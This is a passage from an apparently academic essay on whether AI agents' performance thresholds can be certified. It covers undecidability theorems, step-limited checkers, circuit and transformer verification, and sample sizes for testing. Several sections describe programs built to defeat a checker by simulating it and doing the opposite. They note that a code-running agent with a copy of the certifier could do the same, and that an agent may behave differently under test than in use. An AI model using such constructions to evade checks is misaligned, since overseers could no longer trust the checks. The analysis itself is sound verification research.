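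Without margins, a tail condition can still be at the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy for clocked agents if they are randomized. Suppose that on task i the agent picks n at random, runs p on input i for n steps, and fails if p halts at exactly step n. Its average on task i is 1 exactly when p never halts on i. Suppose also that the tail condition requires tasks with an average below 1 to have a total probability of less than 1. The agent meets this condition exactly when p fails to halt on some input. Whether such an input exists is a Σ2-complete question, so no procedure can confirm every agent that meets the condition or every agent that misses it.

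### What the task distribution has to provide

The margin theorem needs a way to find, for any ε, finitely many tasks that cover all but ε of the probability. This is possible whenever the probabilities are computable. *Quantum entropy and complexity* (2017) defines a computable quantity as one that we can approximate both from below and from above.

Lower estimates alone are enough if we know that the probabilities add up to 1. We keep improving the estimates until they add up to more than 0.99. The probability not yet accounted for is then less than 0.01, so each estimate is off by less than 0.01.

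The sampling procedure that *The Relativity of AGI* assumes is therefore enough, provided that it stops with probability 1. We run the sampler on every sequence of n coin tosses, increasing n until it stops on more than 99% of them. We then test the agent on the tasks that the sampler returned for those sequences.

The weights 2^(−K(e)) in Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence do not meet this requirement. They are lower semicomputable and add up to at most 1, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains, but nobody knows their exact sum in advance. Suppose the shortest description of an environment e found so far has 30 bits. A 12-bit program that is still running may finish tomorrow and also describe e, which would make the estimate of e's weight 262,144 times as large.

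No algorithm can remove this uncertainty. If we could compute the total weight to any accuracy, we could wait until the lower estimates added up to almost that total, and each estimate would then be almost exact. Since every weight is a power of 2, a sufficiently good estimate would determine K(e), but K is not computable.

For any one fixed margin, a suitable finite list of environments and approximate weights exists, and a certifier could have it built in. However, we have no method for finding the list.

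One could replace the weights with computable ones, but these would not be universal. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls the weights 2^(−K) universal because, up to a constant factor, they give each object at least as much probability as any other lower semicomputable distribution does. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, similarly describes a closely related prior for sequences as enumerable but not finitely computable.

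No computable distribution ν has this property, because we can construct another computable distribution that exceeds ν by an arbitrarily large factor on some tasks. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, we find a new task to which ν gives a probability below 4^(−k), and we give it probability 2^(−k) instead. Then ν gives the kth task less than 2^(−k) times the probability that the new distribution gives it. So a test designer can't choose weights that are computable and also have this property.

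Universal intelligence also violates the theorem's first condition, since it adds up rewards over an interaction that never ends. An agent can choose each action promptly and still have a score that nobody can compute. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 when the agent first presses a button, and 0 otherwise. The agent runs p for one more step in each round and presses the button once p halts. Its total reward is 1 if p halts and 0 if it doesn't, so whether an agent meets a threshold is undecidable even for a single task with the widest possible margin.

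Discounting would solve this problem. If rewards count for 5% less each round, those after the first 90 rounds make up less than 1% of the possible total, so the certifier can stop there. Legg and Hutter consider such a discount but reject it because, for any fixed horizon, some tasks require an agent to look further ahead.

### The Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield theorem

Rice's theorem does not hold for the class of all always-halting programs, just as it does not hold for primitive recursive functions. In the 1950s, Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield proved the theorem that takes its place, and Grigori Tseitin proved it independently.

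Suppose a procedure correctly decides some semantic property for every program that always halts. Then for each such program f there is a number n such that the procedure gives the same answer for f and for every always-halting program with the same outputs as f on the first n inputs.

So a certifier for always-halting agents can use only those facts about an agent's behaviour that finitely many of its answers would also reveal. As Hoyrup puts it, a property of these agents' behaviour is decidable from the program exactly when it is decidable by asking for the program's outputs.

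The proof again uses a program that obtains its own text. Suppose that a certifier C accepts f but, however large n is, rejects some program g that agrees with f on the first n inputs. Let h do the following on input y:

1. Run C on h's own text for y steps.
2. If C has not accepted h by then, return f(y).
3. If C accepted h at some step s, find a program g that agrees with f on all inputs below s and that C rejects. Return g(y).

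If C never accepts h, then h computes the same function as f, so C should have accepted it. If C accepts h at step s, then h computes the same function as g, so C should have rejected it. Both cases are contradictory. (A complete proof must also ensure that the search in step 3 ends and finds a program that always halts. It does so by showing that a suitable g exists among the functions that return 0 from some input onwards, which a program can list.)

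The theorem gives a second proof that "mean at least 1" is undecidable. If an agent solves every task, then however many of its answers we check, some other always-halting agent gives the same answers and fails the next task. No finite number of answers therefore shows that the first agent solves every task, so by the theorem no certifier can be right about all always-halting agents. The certifier with a margin of 0.01 is consistent with the theorem because its answer depends on only seven tasks.

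### What the text of a program adds

The theorem assumes a certifier that must handle every always-halting program. For a smaller class, a certifier can learn more from the program than from its outputs. Hoyrup studies classes of always-halting programs that a computer can list, such as programs for the primitive recursive functions or for the functions computable in polynomial time. A certifier that accepts only agents with clocks of a certain kind deals with such a class.

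The programs in such a class can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. In a simple case of Hoyrup's example, a function has the property if, for every n, some program numbered n or lower produces the function's first n outputs. This property depends only on the function, so it is semantic.

To decide the property for program 1,000, we only need to check values of n below 1,000, because from n = 1,000 on, program 1,000 itself has a small enough number and produces the right outputs. For each smaller n, we run programs 0 to n on the first n inputs and see whether any of them matches program 1,000's outputs. All these programs halt, so the check ends.

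Someone who sees only the outputs can never confirm the property. Whatever the first n outputs are, programs 0 to n + 1 produce at most n + 2 different values for the next one. The property fails if the next output is none of these values, and the usual classes contain functions that continue this way.

Hoyrup shows that, beyond the function's outputs, a program's text provides only an upper bound on the program's number, which is roughly a bound on its length. If a procedure can confirm a property of the function from the program, someone who has only the outputs and an upper bound k on the number can confirm it too. They go through all programs numbered up to k, discard each one whose outputs turn out to differ, and run the procedure on the others. Once they have discarded or confirmed every program, they know that the function has the property, because its own program is among those they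 checked and they can't have discarded it.

According to Hoyrup, the same holds for the class of all programs that always halt. A bound on the number can therefore help confirm a property of these programs too, although it doesn't make any more properties decidable. In 1958, Richard Friedberg found a property that one can confirm from the program but not from its outputs.

A bound on an agent's length is not enough to decide whether the agent meets an exact performance threshold. Only finitely many agents fit within the bound, so there is some task by which every agent that ever fails has failed at least once. But the agent built from p and x may first fail when p halts, and no computable function of the length of p and x bounds when that happens.

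### A halting requirement for AI systems

Melo, Máximo and colleagues proposed in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that developers should build AI systems that always halt. The article was published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. It assumes a computable judge, a function that takes an input and the system's output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the judge returns true for every input. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned.

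An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always halts. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never halt, so developers limit the length of its output. But an agent usually calls the model in an outer loop, which may run forever even if every call ends. Melo and colleagues would put a counter on the whole loop, or build one into the model, so that the system must reach a final state after a fixed number of rounds. This also removes the problem of the agent that waits to press the button.

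Their claim about what follows is too strong. They argue that if halting is decidable for a class of systems, other non-trivial properties become decidable too, including alignment. Their own example is a network whose input has a fixed length of L bits. One can run it on all 2^L inputs and ask the judge about each output, which is impractical but always ends. With inputs of unlimited length, the claim is false. Let the judge accept only correct answers. The clocked agent that fails when p halts always stops, yet the judge accepts all its outputs exactly when p never halts. The bound on the input does as much work in their example as the halting requirement. (*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* objects to the proposal on different grounds, concerning finite systems of every size.)

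The published version also suggests defining the system's utility as the reward for the state it reaches minus a penalty that grows with time and eventually exceeds any reward. For instance, if no reward exceeds 100 and the penalty after t steps is e^(0.01t), running for more than 460 steps always gives a negative utility. A system that maximises this utility therefore has a reason to stop. But this doesn't show that a particular program maximises it, which is the kind of question that the article proves undecidable. A step counter stops the program whether or not it maximises the utility.

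Because the system always halts, its outputs can be filtered. A judge checks each output, and the filter replaces any that the judge rejects with a harmless default. Every final output then satisfies the judge, without anyone having to analyse the network. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the defaults may make the system less accurate, and that the judge is the hard part to write.

A filter of this kind works better for enforcing prohibitions than for guaranteeing performance thresholds. "I can't help with that" may be acceptable on every input, but an agent that always gives this response has a low mean score. The filter could guarantee a high score only if its default response were a good answer to each task, which would make the agent unnecessary.

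Their other proposal is to start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property. The approach suits halting because running one always-halting program after another gives a program that always halts.

A pipeline can miss a performance threshold that each of its stages meets. Suppose the pipeline solves a task only if every stage succeeds, and each stage fails on 5% of tasks. With two stages, the pipeline may fail on up to 10% of tasks, and with ten stages, on up to 50%. A proof that the pipeline meets the threshold therefore needs stricter thresholds for the stages, or information about whether they fail on the same tasks.

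## Finite agents and finite task sets: decidable at a cost

With finitely many tasks and a step limit on every run, a certifier can decide every threshold predicate, without needing a margin, by running the agent on all the tasks, as in the earlier example with four tasks. The probabilities and scores have to be exact fractions, as they are in any practical test. For N tasks and a limit of T steps per run, this takes about N × T steps, or 2^r times as many if the agent tosses r coins on each task.

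If each task consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a million possible tasks. If the agent takes a million steps on each, a computer that performs a billion steps per second can run them all in under 20 minutes. With 100 facts per task, the same computer would need about 4 × 10^19 years. A certifier can avoid such long running times only if it can work out the results of the runs from the agent's program.

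### Asking the checker and doing the opposite

Pérez-Acle proved that no checker can save much on T. The theorem is about the rule against opening the safe, this time with a limit. Let D be a checker that takes a program and a number T and always determines correctly whether the program opens the safe within T steps. For each T, there is a program d_T that does the following:

1. Run D on d_T's own text and the number T.
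2. If D returns "permitted", open the safe. If D returns "forbidden", stop without opening it.

Suppose D finishes early enough for d_T to act within T steps. Then "permitted" is wrong because d_T opens the safe, and "forbidden" is wrong because d_T leaves it shut. Since D is never wrong, its answer must come too late for d_T to use. So d_T has not opened the safe by step T, and D can correctly return "permitted" after running for roughly T steps.

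The word "roughly" allows for the extra steps needed to run D inside another program. If d_T takes ten steps to simulate each step of D, a limit of a million means that D must run for at least about 100,000 steps. On ordinary computer models, this factor depends on D but not on T, so the number of steps D needs grows in proportion to T. The text of d_T hardly grows, because T appears in it only as a number. Adding three digits to that number makes D's job a thousand times longer.

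The construction also works for performance thresholds. Suppose an agent starts each task by running the certifier on the agent's own text, then answers wrongly if the verdict is "pass" and correctly if it is "fail". If correct answers take little time, the certifier must run for about T steps on this agent. But running the agent on every task takes N × T steps, so the theorem doesn't rule out a certifier that saves time by testing fewer tasks.

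Unlike most results about how much computation a problem requires, this one doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture. In practice, an operator can run a program in a sandbox for T steps and block the safe if the program tries to open it. In the worst case, a check that is always right takes about as long as the sandbox run, so a check that is faster on every program must sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

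Pérez-Acle also ran the construction against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the whole limit was always right. The other seven were faster, and included one that searched the text for the forbidden instruction and one that judged programs by their length. Each of the seven was wrong about its own adversary at every limit. For example, with a limit of 1,024, a checker that stops halfway runs the program for 512 steps, and its adversary opens the safe at step 515.

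### An agent with m bits of memory

A memory limit also makes the safe rule decidable, even without a step limit. A deterministic program with m bits of state, including its position in the text, has only 2^m possible configurations. If it is still running after 2^m steps, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever, so a checker can stop at that point.

A program can take nearly that long to do anything. One that counts upwards in an m-bit register and opens the safe when the register is full takes about 2^m steps. For m = 100, this is 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. (A checker that recognises counting loops would of course see it coming.)

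Pérez-Acle concludes that any always-correct checker can need on the order of 2^m steps to check finite agents. The proof sets T = 2^m in the budget theorem, which gives a program whose text has about m bits. However, this program runs the checker, so it may need far more than m bits of memory. The proof therefore doesn't show that agents with m bits of memory take this long to check. A checker can answer the question for short programs using memory polynomial in m, so the question is in the class PSPACE. A proof that it always takes exponential time would show that PSPACE is larger than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it.

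A checker that is always right about programs with m bits of state must itself use nearly m bits of memory, with the shortfall depending on the length of the checker's code. If it used less, an m-bit program could contain the checker, run it on the program's own code, and make the verdict wrong by doing the opposite.

### How 2.2 million random programs behave

The program d_T is constructed only to make its checker fail. To see how often ordinary programs are hard to check, Pérez-Acle drew 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, and ran them for various numbers of steps. The counts exclude programs whose long-run behaviour the method could not determine.

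Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, meaning that they open the safe at some point. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. For unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. At every program length, at least half of the unsafe programs opened the safe within 6 steps.

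Longer programs can wait longer, so no fixed number of steps works for every length. But few random programs do wait, and Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". This is fair for programs drawn at random, though a test can score well on them just because few are unsafe. A checker that permitted everything would have been right 98.4% of the time.

Developers keep the agents that pass their tests rather than drawing agents at random, and this changes the share of unsafe agents that a later test misses. If someone discards every 24-instruction program that opens the safe within 8 steps, the 16-step test misses nearly 10% of the remaining unsafe programs, compared with 2.9% of the original ones. A program written with no intent to deceive can also wait for a long time. Pérez-Acle's program, which opens the safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture,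 passed a test of a million steps.

Longer tests don't remove every kind of error. In the same sample, a test of the confidentiality rule, which requires the same report for both secret memos, wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs at a given length. The rate did not fall between 64 and 4,096 steps. The programs rejected at 4,096 steps all publish the same endless sequence for both memos, but at different speeds, so one copy is ahead whenever the test stops. These errors arise because a finite test is checking a rule about endless runs. A performance threshold with a built-in step limit avoids them, because only the behaviour up to the limit counts.

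### Counting the inputs that a circuit accepts

To see whether a certifier can run fewer tasks, suppose each run is short but there are very many tasks. The standard model is a Boolean circuit, a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates with n input bits and one output bit. The input describes the task, and the circuit contains both the agent and the grader, so it outputs 1, or "accepts" the input, when the agent's answer is correct. If all 2^n inputs are equally likely, the mean score is the share of inputs the circuit accepts.

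Deciding whether the mean is above 0 is exactly Circuit-SAT, the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a circuit accepts any input. Circuit-SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

Other thresholds are at least as hard. We can add one input bit to any circuit c so that the new circuit outputs 1 when that bit is 1 and otherwise does what c does. The new circuit's mean output is 1/2 plus half the mean of c, so it is above 1/2 exactly when c accepts some input. For example, if c has 10 input bits and accepts a single input, the new mean is 1/2 + 1/2048.

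A fast certifier that worked for every threshold could also be used to count the accepted inputs exactly. A binary search, testing whether the mean is at least 1/2, then at least 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, would find the number after about n tests. Exact counting problems of this kind form the class #P, and complexity theorists generally believe the hardest of them are harder than NP-complete problems.

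Rice's theorem suggests that every nontrivial property of the number of inputs a circuit accepts should be hard to decide, and Borchert and Stephan (1996) proved in *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory* that every such property is UP-hard. UP contains the NP problems in which each yes-instance has exactly one witness. For example, suppose we can test whether the number of accepted inputs is prime, and we want to know whether a circuit accepts no input or exactly one. We add spare input bits and make the new circuit accept exactly 3 additional inputs. The total is then 3, which is prime, or 4, which is not, so the test distinguishes the two cases. Any nontrivial property of the number has a similar point where adding 1 changes the answer.

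Hemaspaandra and Rothe strengthened this result from problems with at most one solution to problems with at most some constant number of solutions. They also considered a harder class, SPP, in which a method must distinguish a count of 2^k from a count of 2^k + 1. The boundary trick still works if one can quickly find a boundary above 2^k. This is possible for properties like "even", because numbers with and without the property are easy to find at every size. It fails for properties with enormous gaps, and for those that only finitely many numbers have (finite) or lack (cofinite). For finite and cofinite properties, they showed that SPP-hardness would imply an unlikely relationship between complexity classes.

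Their results concern the number of accepted inputs, whereas a mean condition depends on the share of inputs accepted. Six accepted inputs give a mean of 0.75 with 3 input bits and 0.375 with 4. Borchert and Stephan have a version of their theorem for shares, but the reduction with one extra bit already gives NP-hardness, which is stronger than UP-hardness. The analogues of Rice's theorem therefore add little to the direct argument when the property is a performance threshold, though they matter more for other properties of the count.

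Rice's theorem also suggests that all one can do with a program is run it. A procedure that can only run a circuit with n input bits needs on the order of 2^n runs to find out whether it ever outputs 1. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) examines the conjecture that reading the circuit never helps much. Under this Black-Box Hypothesis, if a fast procedure can decide a property of the function from the circuit, another fast procedure can decide it by running the circuit, given only a bound on the circuit's size. Hoyrup's theorem about always-halting programs is similar in that a program's text adds only a bound on its length to what running it reveals, but running time plays no part in the theorem.

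Proving the Black-Box Hypothesis is likely to be difficult, because a proof would imply that P and NP differ. Impagliazzo and colleagues gave evidence that disproving it is difficult too, because a strong enough counterexample would yield a surprisingly fast method for Circuit-SAT. So if reading circuits does help with thresholds, we may not find out soon. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), the hypothesis fails for some problems that come with a promise about the input. A margin is also a promise, but this result doesn't show that reading the circuit helps when there is a margin.

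### Neural networks and transformers

A neural network with a fixed number of inputs is close to a circuit, since a computer stores each input with a limited number of digits. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's violation rate as the share of inputs in a chosen region on which it breaks a given rule. A limit on this rate is a tail condition in which every input is an equally likely task. Deciding whether the rate is above 0 is NP-complete, and counting the violations is #P-complete.

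Their small example has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the output must not be negative. With two decimal places, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 input points. The network's output is negative on 8,951 of them, or 87.7%.

The method finds this number without running the network on every point. It uses an existing verification tool to check whether the region contains any violation, and whether it contains any point without one. If only one kind of point occurs, the whole region is settled. Otherwise the method cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each part. This can save a lot of computation on a well-behaved network, but the method fails on even moderately large networks, so Marzari and colleagues also offer a randomised method that gives a bound with a stated confidence.

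Großmann (2026) cites several such results in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, including Agarwal's proof that verifying alignment is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, and argues that general guarantees are out of reach. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results, which do not mean that every network is hard to verify. Verification tools for feed-forward networks have made substantial progress and are compared in a yearly competition.

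Language models are based on another kind of network, the transformer, which reads texts of varying length. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports little work on verifying transformers. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied simplified transformers whose attention picks out a single position in the text at each step. They asked whether a given transformer of this kind accepts any text at all. The question is decidable even though there are infinitely many texts, because each of these transformers is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and no other memory.

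The automaton can be enormous. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so solving it requires memory exponential in the size of the network and, under standard assumptions, doubly exponential time. The proof uses transformers that check whether a text counts correctly up to a huge number. A transformer of size polynomial in n can reject every text shorter than 2^(2^n) symbols and accept a longer one. For n = 7, the shortest accepted text has at least 3 × 10^38 symbols.

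No deployed model can read a text this long. For a model with a context limit, the question is in NP if we count that limit as part of the problem's size, because a single run of the network can confirm that it accepts a proposed text. The result of Bergsträßer and colleagues is therefore a good reason not to expect a general verifier for texts of any length, but a weaker reason for pessimism about a model with a fixed context window.

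Decidability also depends on numerical precision. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable for two common types of transformer if their numbers can have any finite number of digits. Fixing the number of digits and the input length makes everything finite again, but certification from examples can still be hard. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) considers such transformers and adds an attention head that detects whether the input belongs to a particular set, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Every function that the original architecture can compute is then hard to certify from examples in the enlarged one.

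### Which class a language-model agent belongs to

According to some theorems, transformers are very limited; according to others, they can compute any computable function. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, explains that their abilities depend on depth, width, precision, positional encoding and input length. It also matters whether the model can write intermediate steps to a scratchpad and read them back. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a recent proof by Kozachinskiy and colleagues that transformers with a scratchpad are Turing-complete. Such proofs assume the scratchpad can grow without limit.

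A deployed model has fixed weights, numbers of fixed precision and a limited context window. If it runs in a loop and drops whatever no longer fits in the window, the text in the window is its entire state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are about 10^5,000,000 possible full windows, so the agent is a very large finite-state machine. A recurrent network is finite-state for the same reason. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that one with D stored numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states, which is 2^65,536 for 4,096 numbers of 16 bits.

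External memory changes this. A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. If a model can reliably follow such a table, and read and extend a file without limit, the file can serve as the tape and the combination is computationally universal. A tool that runs code written by the model has the same effect and requires less reliability from the model.

Every real disk is finite, so one could insist that this agent is finite-state too. But a terabyte holds 8 × 10^12 bits, and waiting up to 2^(8 × 10^12) steps for a configuration to repeat is not a method of verification. A step limit is far more useful, because it works whatever memory the agent has:

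| Deterministic agent on finitely many tasks | Class | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Has a step limit, with or without external memory | clocked | decidable by running to the limit |
| Has no step limit, and no memory outside its context window | finite-state | decidable by running until a state repeats |
| Has no step limit, and unlimited external memory | unrestricted | undecidable |

Pérez-Acle likewise uses a fixed bound on running time as one test of whether the undecidability theorems apply to a system. The blockchain Ethereum has such a bound because it limits the computation in every transaction. Operators of AI agents commonly set time limits or cap the number of model calls. If a computer can also simulate the tasks, those agents belong in the top row and the budget theorem applies to them. An agent that can run code could even carry out the theorem's construction if it had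 a copy of the certifier.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite hardware

Melo and colleagues hoped to make alignment decidable by building systems that always halt. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026), Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting AI to finite machines does not remove undecidability. The argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

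Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about first-order sentences, which use "for all objects" and "there is an object" to describe a structure, meaning a set of objects and the relations between them. It states that no procedure can list exactly those sentences that are true in every finite structure. The proof turns a Turing machine into a sentence that describes a grid of times and tape cells. The grid must begin with the machine's starting position, follow the machine's rules from each time to the next, and contain a time at which the machine halts. A finite grid can satisfy the sentence exactly when the machine halts, so a method for deciding whether a sentence is true in some finite structure would solve the halting problem.

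Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide safety for any fixed finite structure, but claims that a certificate has to cover all possible finite hardware configurations, and that this universal problem is undecidable.

Certifying one agent doesn't require solving the universal problem. The certifier receives a program and its memory size or step limit, then runs the program. The same procedure works for every finite agent, however large, and never has to consider all sizes at once. Likewise, anyone can check that 1,000 is the sum of two primes without knowing whether every even number above 2 is.

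The universal problem matters to a developer who wants to certify a design once for every machine a customer might install it on. An agent might use its spare memory to simulate some program p and start giving wrong answers if p halts. It works well on a machine with too little memory to finish the simulation, but fails on a larger one if the simulation finishes. No procedure can decide for every such design whether it is good on all machines. The developer can still certify each combination of design and machine separately, but has to do so again after an upgrade.

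Gumbau Mezquita also argues for the universal version on the grounds that an AI system may modify itself and so produce a new configuration. But if the system can only rewrite its own fixed memory, all its later versions are states of the same finite machine, and a run of the whole machine includes them. The argument works only for a system that can acquire more hardware, and a system with no limit on its memory is not finite in the sense Melo and colleagues meant.

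The paper also argues that even a fixed finite structure can take too long to check, and concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable. Its example is chess, which has about 10^44 positions. Working backwards from the final positions would in principle find the best move in every position, but no computer could finish. For the general claim, Gumbau Mezquita relies on PSPACE-hardness and the assumption that P and PSPACE differ, and infers that some specifications have no verification procedure faster than exponential. This goes too far, because the assumption excludes only polynomial time, and there are running times between polynomial and exponential. For programs with a step limit T, the budget theorem gives a firmer version of the conclusion. It shows, without that assumption, that an always-correct checker must sometimes take time proportional to T.

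## What testing on sampled tasks can establish

A computer would take about 4 × 10^19 years to run an agent on every task that 100 yes-or-no facts can describe. The same computer can run the agent on 738 of those tasks, picked at random, in less than a second, and this estimates the mean score over all the tasks to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The estimate will occasionally be off by more than that, and it depends on some assumptions about the tasks and the agent.

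### Estimating a mean from 738 tasks

Draw n tasks independently from μ, run the agent once on each, and average the scores. Let a be this average and m the true mean. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that a is off by t or more:

> P(|a − m| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

It holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1. The proof has four steps:

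1. Pick a number λ > 0 and let Z be exp(λ · n(a − m)). Then a exceeds m by at least t exactly when Z is at least exp(λnt). A positive quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its expected value divided by c, so this happens with probability at most E[Z] · exp(−λnt).
2. Because the scores are independent, E[Z] is a product of n factors E[exp(λ(X − m))], one for each score X. The logarithm of such a factor is 0 at λ = 0 and has slope 0 there. Its second derivative is always the variance of some distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, which is at most 1/4. Each factor is therefore at most exp(λ²/8).
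3. The probability is then at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnt). Choosing λ = 4t makes this exp(−2nt²).
4. The same bound holds for averages that are too low, which gives the factor of 2.

For t = 0.05, the right-hand side is at most 0.05 once n reaches ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, so 738 tasks are enough.

The formula does not depend on the total number of tasks. The tester needs some way of drawing tasks, but does not need to know their probabilities or read the agent's program. Greater confidence requires relatively few additional tasks. For the same margin of error, 2,902 tasks reduce the chance of exceeding it from 5% to one in a million. Greater precision requires many more, with 18,445 tasks needed for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence.

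Suppose the threshold is a mean of 0.75 and the agent averages 0.81 on 738 tasks. The tester can then claim a mean above 0.76. If the agent averages 0.77 instead, the true mean could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.82, so the test doesn't establish whether the agent meets the threshold.

### 299 tasks without a failure

For a tail condition, a task counts as a failure if the agent scores below θ′ on it. An agent that fails on a share p of the tasks has probability (1 − p)^n of completing n independent tasks without a failure. This probability is 0.0495 for p = 0.01 and n = 299, and it decreases as p increases. So 299 tasks without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Hoeffding's inequality would require 14,979 tasks for the same conclusion, because it allows for the greatest possible variation in scores, while the outcomes of an agent that rarely fails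 vary little.

A test can still support the claim that an agent fails less than 1% of the time after one failure, if the tester planned to allow for it. An agent with a failure rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of failing at most once in 473 tasks. The number of tasks required grows in proportion as the failure rate to be ruled out gets smaller. If no failures are allowed, it is roughly 3,000 for a rate of one in a thousand and three million for one in a million.

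The tail condition is harder to test for randomised agents, because a task's score Π is an average over runs and can't be determined from a single run. The earlier agent that fails one run in five on every task meets a tail condition at 0.5, but it would almost certainly fail at least once in 299 single runs. To estimate Π to within 0.05 on all 299 tasks at once, with 95% confidence, the tester needs 1,878 runs of each task, or about 560,000 in total. A mean condition doesn't have this problem, because the score from one run per task has the right expected value.

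### What the sample sizes assume

The tasks must be drawn independently from the stated distribution μ. The agent must also start every task in the same state, since an agent that keeps memories between tasks could do well on the first thousand and badly afterwards.

The tester must choose the agent and the number of tasks before drawing the sample. An agent with a 2% failure rate passes all 299 tasks in a sample only 0.24% of the time. But if a developer submits 1,000 such agents, or the same one 1,000 times, the chance that at least one attempt passes every task is 91%. The confidence level describes how often a single test goes wrong, so it does not apply to the best result among many. A larger sample can correct for this. With 1,659 tasks, the mean scores of 100 candidates are all within 0.05 of their true values with 95% confidence.

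*The Relativity of AGI* contains a bound for agents that have learned from the tasks used to judge them. Let I be the mutual information between the finished agent and its n practice tasks, a measure of how much the agent reveals about them. The agent's average on those tasks differs from its true mean, in expectation, by at most √(2I/n). If learning consists only of choosing the best of 100 candidates, I is at most ln(100) = 4.6, and with 738 tasks the bound is about 0.11. A small I therefore keeps the two scores close together. The practice score is poor evidence of general performance when an agent has memorised its practice tasks. Majumdar draws the opposite conclusion from the bound, that gains on the practice tasks cannot reliably certify general gains when I is small.

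A time limit is necessary too, because an unfinished run has no score, and the tester can't know whether it will ever finish. If unfinished runs score 0, the sample estimates the mean under that limit. Removing the limit can't lower the mean, provided that the scoring doesn't penalize slowness. A good result therefore supports "mean above θ" for an agent with unlimited time, but a bad result doesn't refute it. This matches the earlier classification, in which one can confirm that an agent exceeds the threshold but not that it fails to.

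Finally, the agent must behave in the test as it does in use. For current AI systems this is probably the hardest assumption to defend.

### Randomised checkers and Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns deterministic procedures, but its conclusion also holds for randomized procedures if their chance of error has to be small for every program.

Suppose a randomised checker R is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program. The following procedure uses R to judge a program p without any randomness:

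1. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, go through all 2^n sequences of n coin tosses, and run R on p for n steps with each sequence.
2. Work out the share of sequences on which R returned yes, and the share on which it returned no.
3. Stop as soon as one of these shares exceeds 1/2, and return that answer.

Suppose a randomised checker R tests whether programs meet a performance threshold, and is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program. A deterministic procedure can then run R for n steps on every sequence of n coin flips, increasing n until more than half of the sequences give the same answer, and return that answer. The share for the correct answer rises towards at least 2/3, so it eventually passes 1/2, while the share for the wrong answer never exceeds 1/3. The procedure therefore always stops and is always right, even if R sometimes runs forever. So if a threshold is undecidable,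 every randomised checker for it is right with probability below 2/3 on some programs.

Such programs aren't hard to find for the test with 738 tasks. The clocked agent described earlier fails only task s if a program p halts at step s, and fails no task if p never halts. If p halts at step 100, the sample will almost certainly not include task 100, so the sample average will be 1, just as it is when p never halts. The claim that the mean is above 0.95 is correct in both cases, but the claim that it is at least 1 is correct only if p never halts, and the test can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

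The error can be much larger when the score is defined without a time limit. For example, an agent might first simulate a program p and then perform as well as an agent with a mean score of 0.86. If p halts only after the tester's time limit, every test run scores 0. The estimate of 0 is then correct for the time-limited score but 0.86 too low for the unlimited one.

So sampling does not make any undecidable threshold decidable. It is reliable for agents that always halt and whose means keep a known margin from the threshold, but a deterministic certifier already exists for those agents, so sampling only saves time. Near an exact threshold, it may not save time either. The earlier circuit with 11 input bits had a mean of 1/2 + 1/2048 if a smaller circuit accepted a single input, and 1/2 if it accepted none. Separating these values by Hoeffding's inequality takes about 31 million random inputs,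 although the circuit has only 2,048 possible inputs.

### When the evaluator doesn't know the distribution

Majumdar has a separate argument against testing, which does not depend on computability. In Theorem 6.6 of the paper, an evaluator sees n random tasks and the complete record of what the agent did on them, but does not know the distribution μ they came from. The evaluator then applies some rule to decide whether the agent meets the AGI predicate. The theorem claims that for every rule there are two distributions, μ0 under which the agent qualifies and μ1 under which it doesn't, such that

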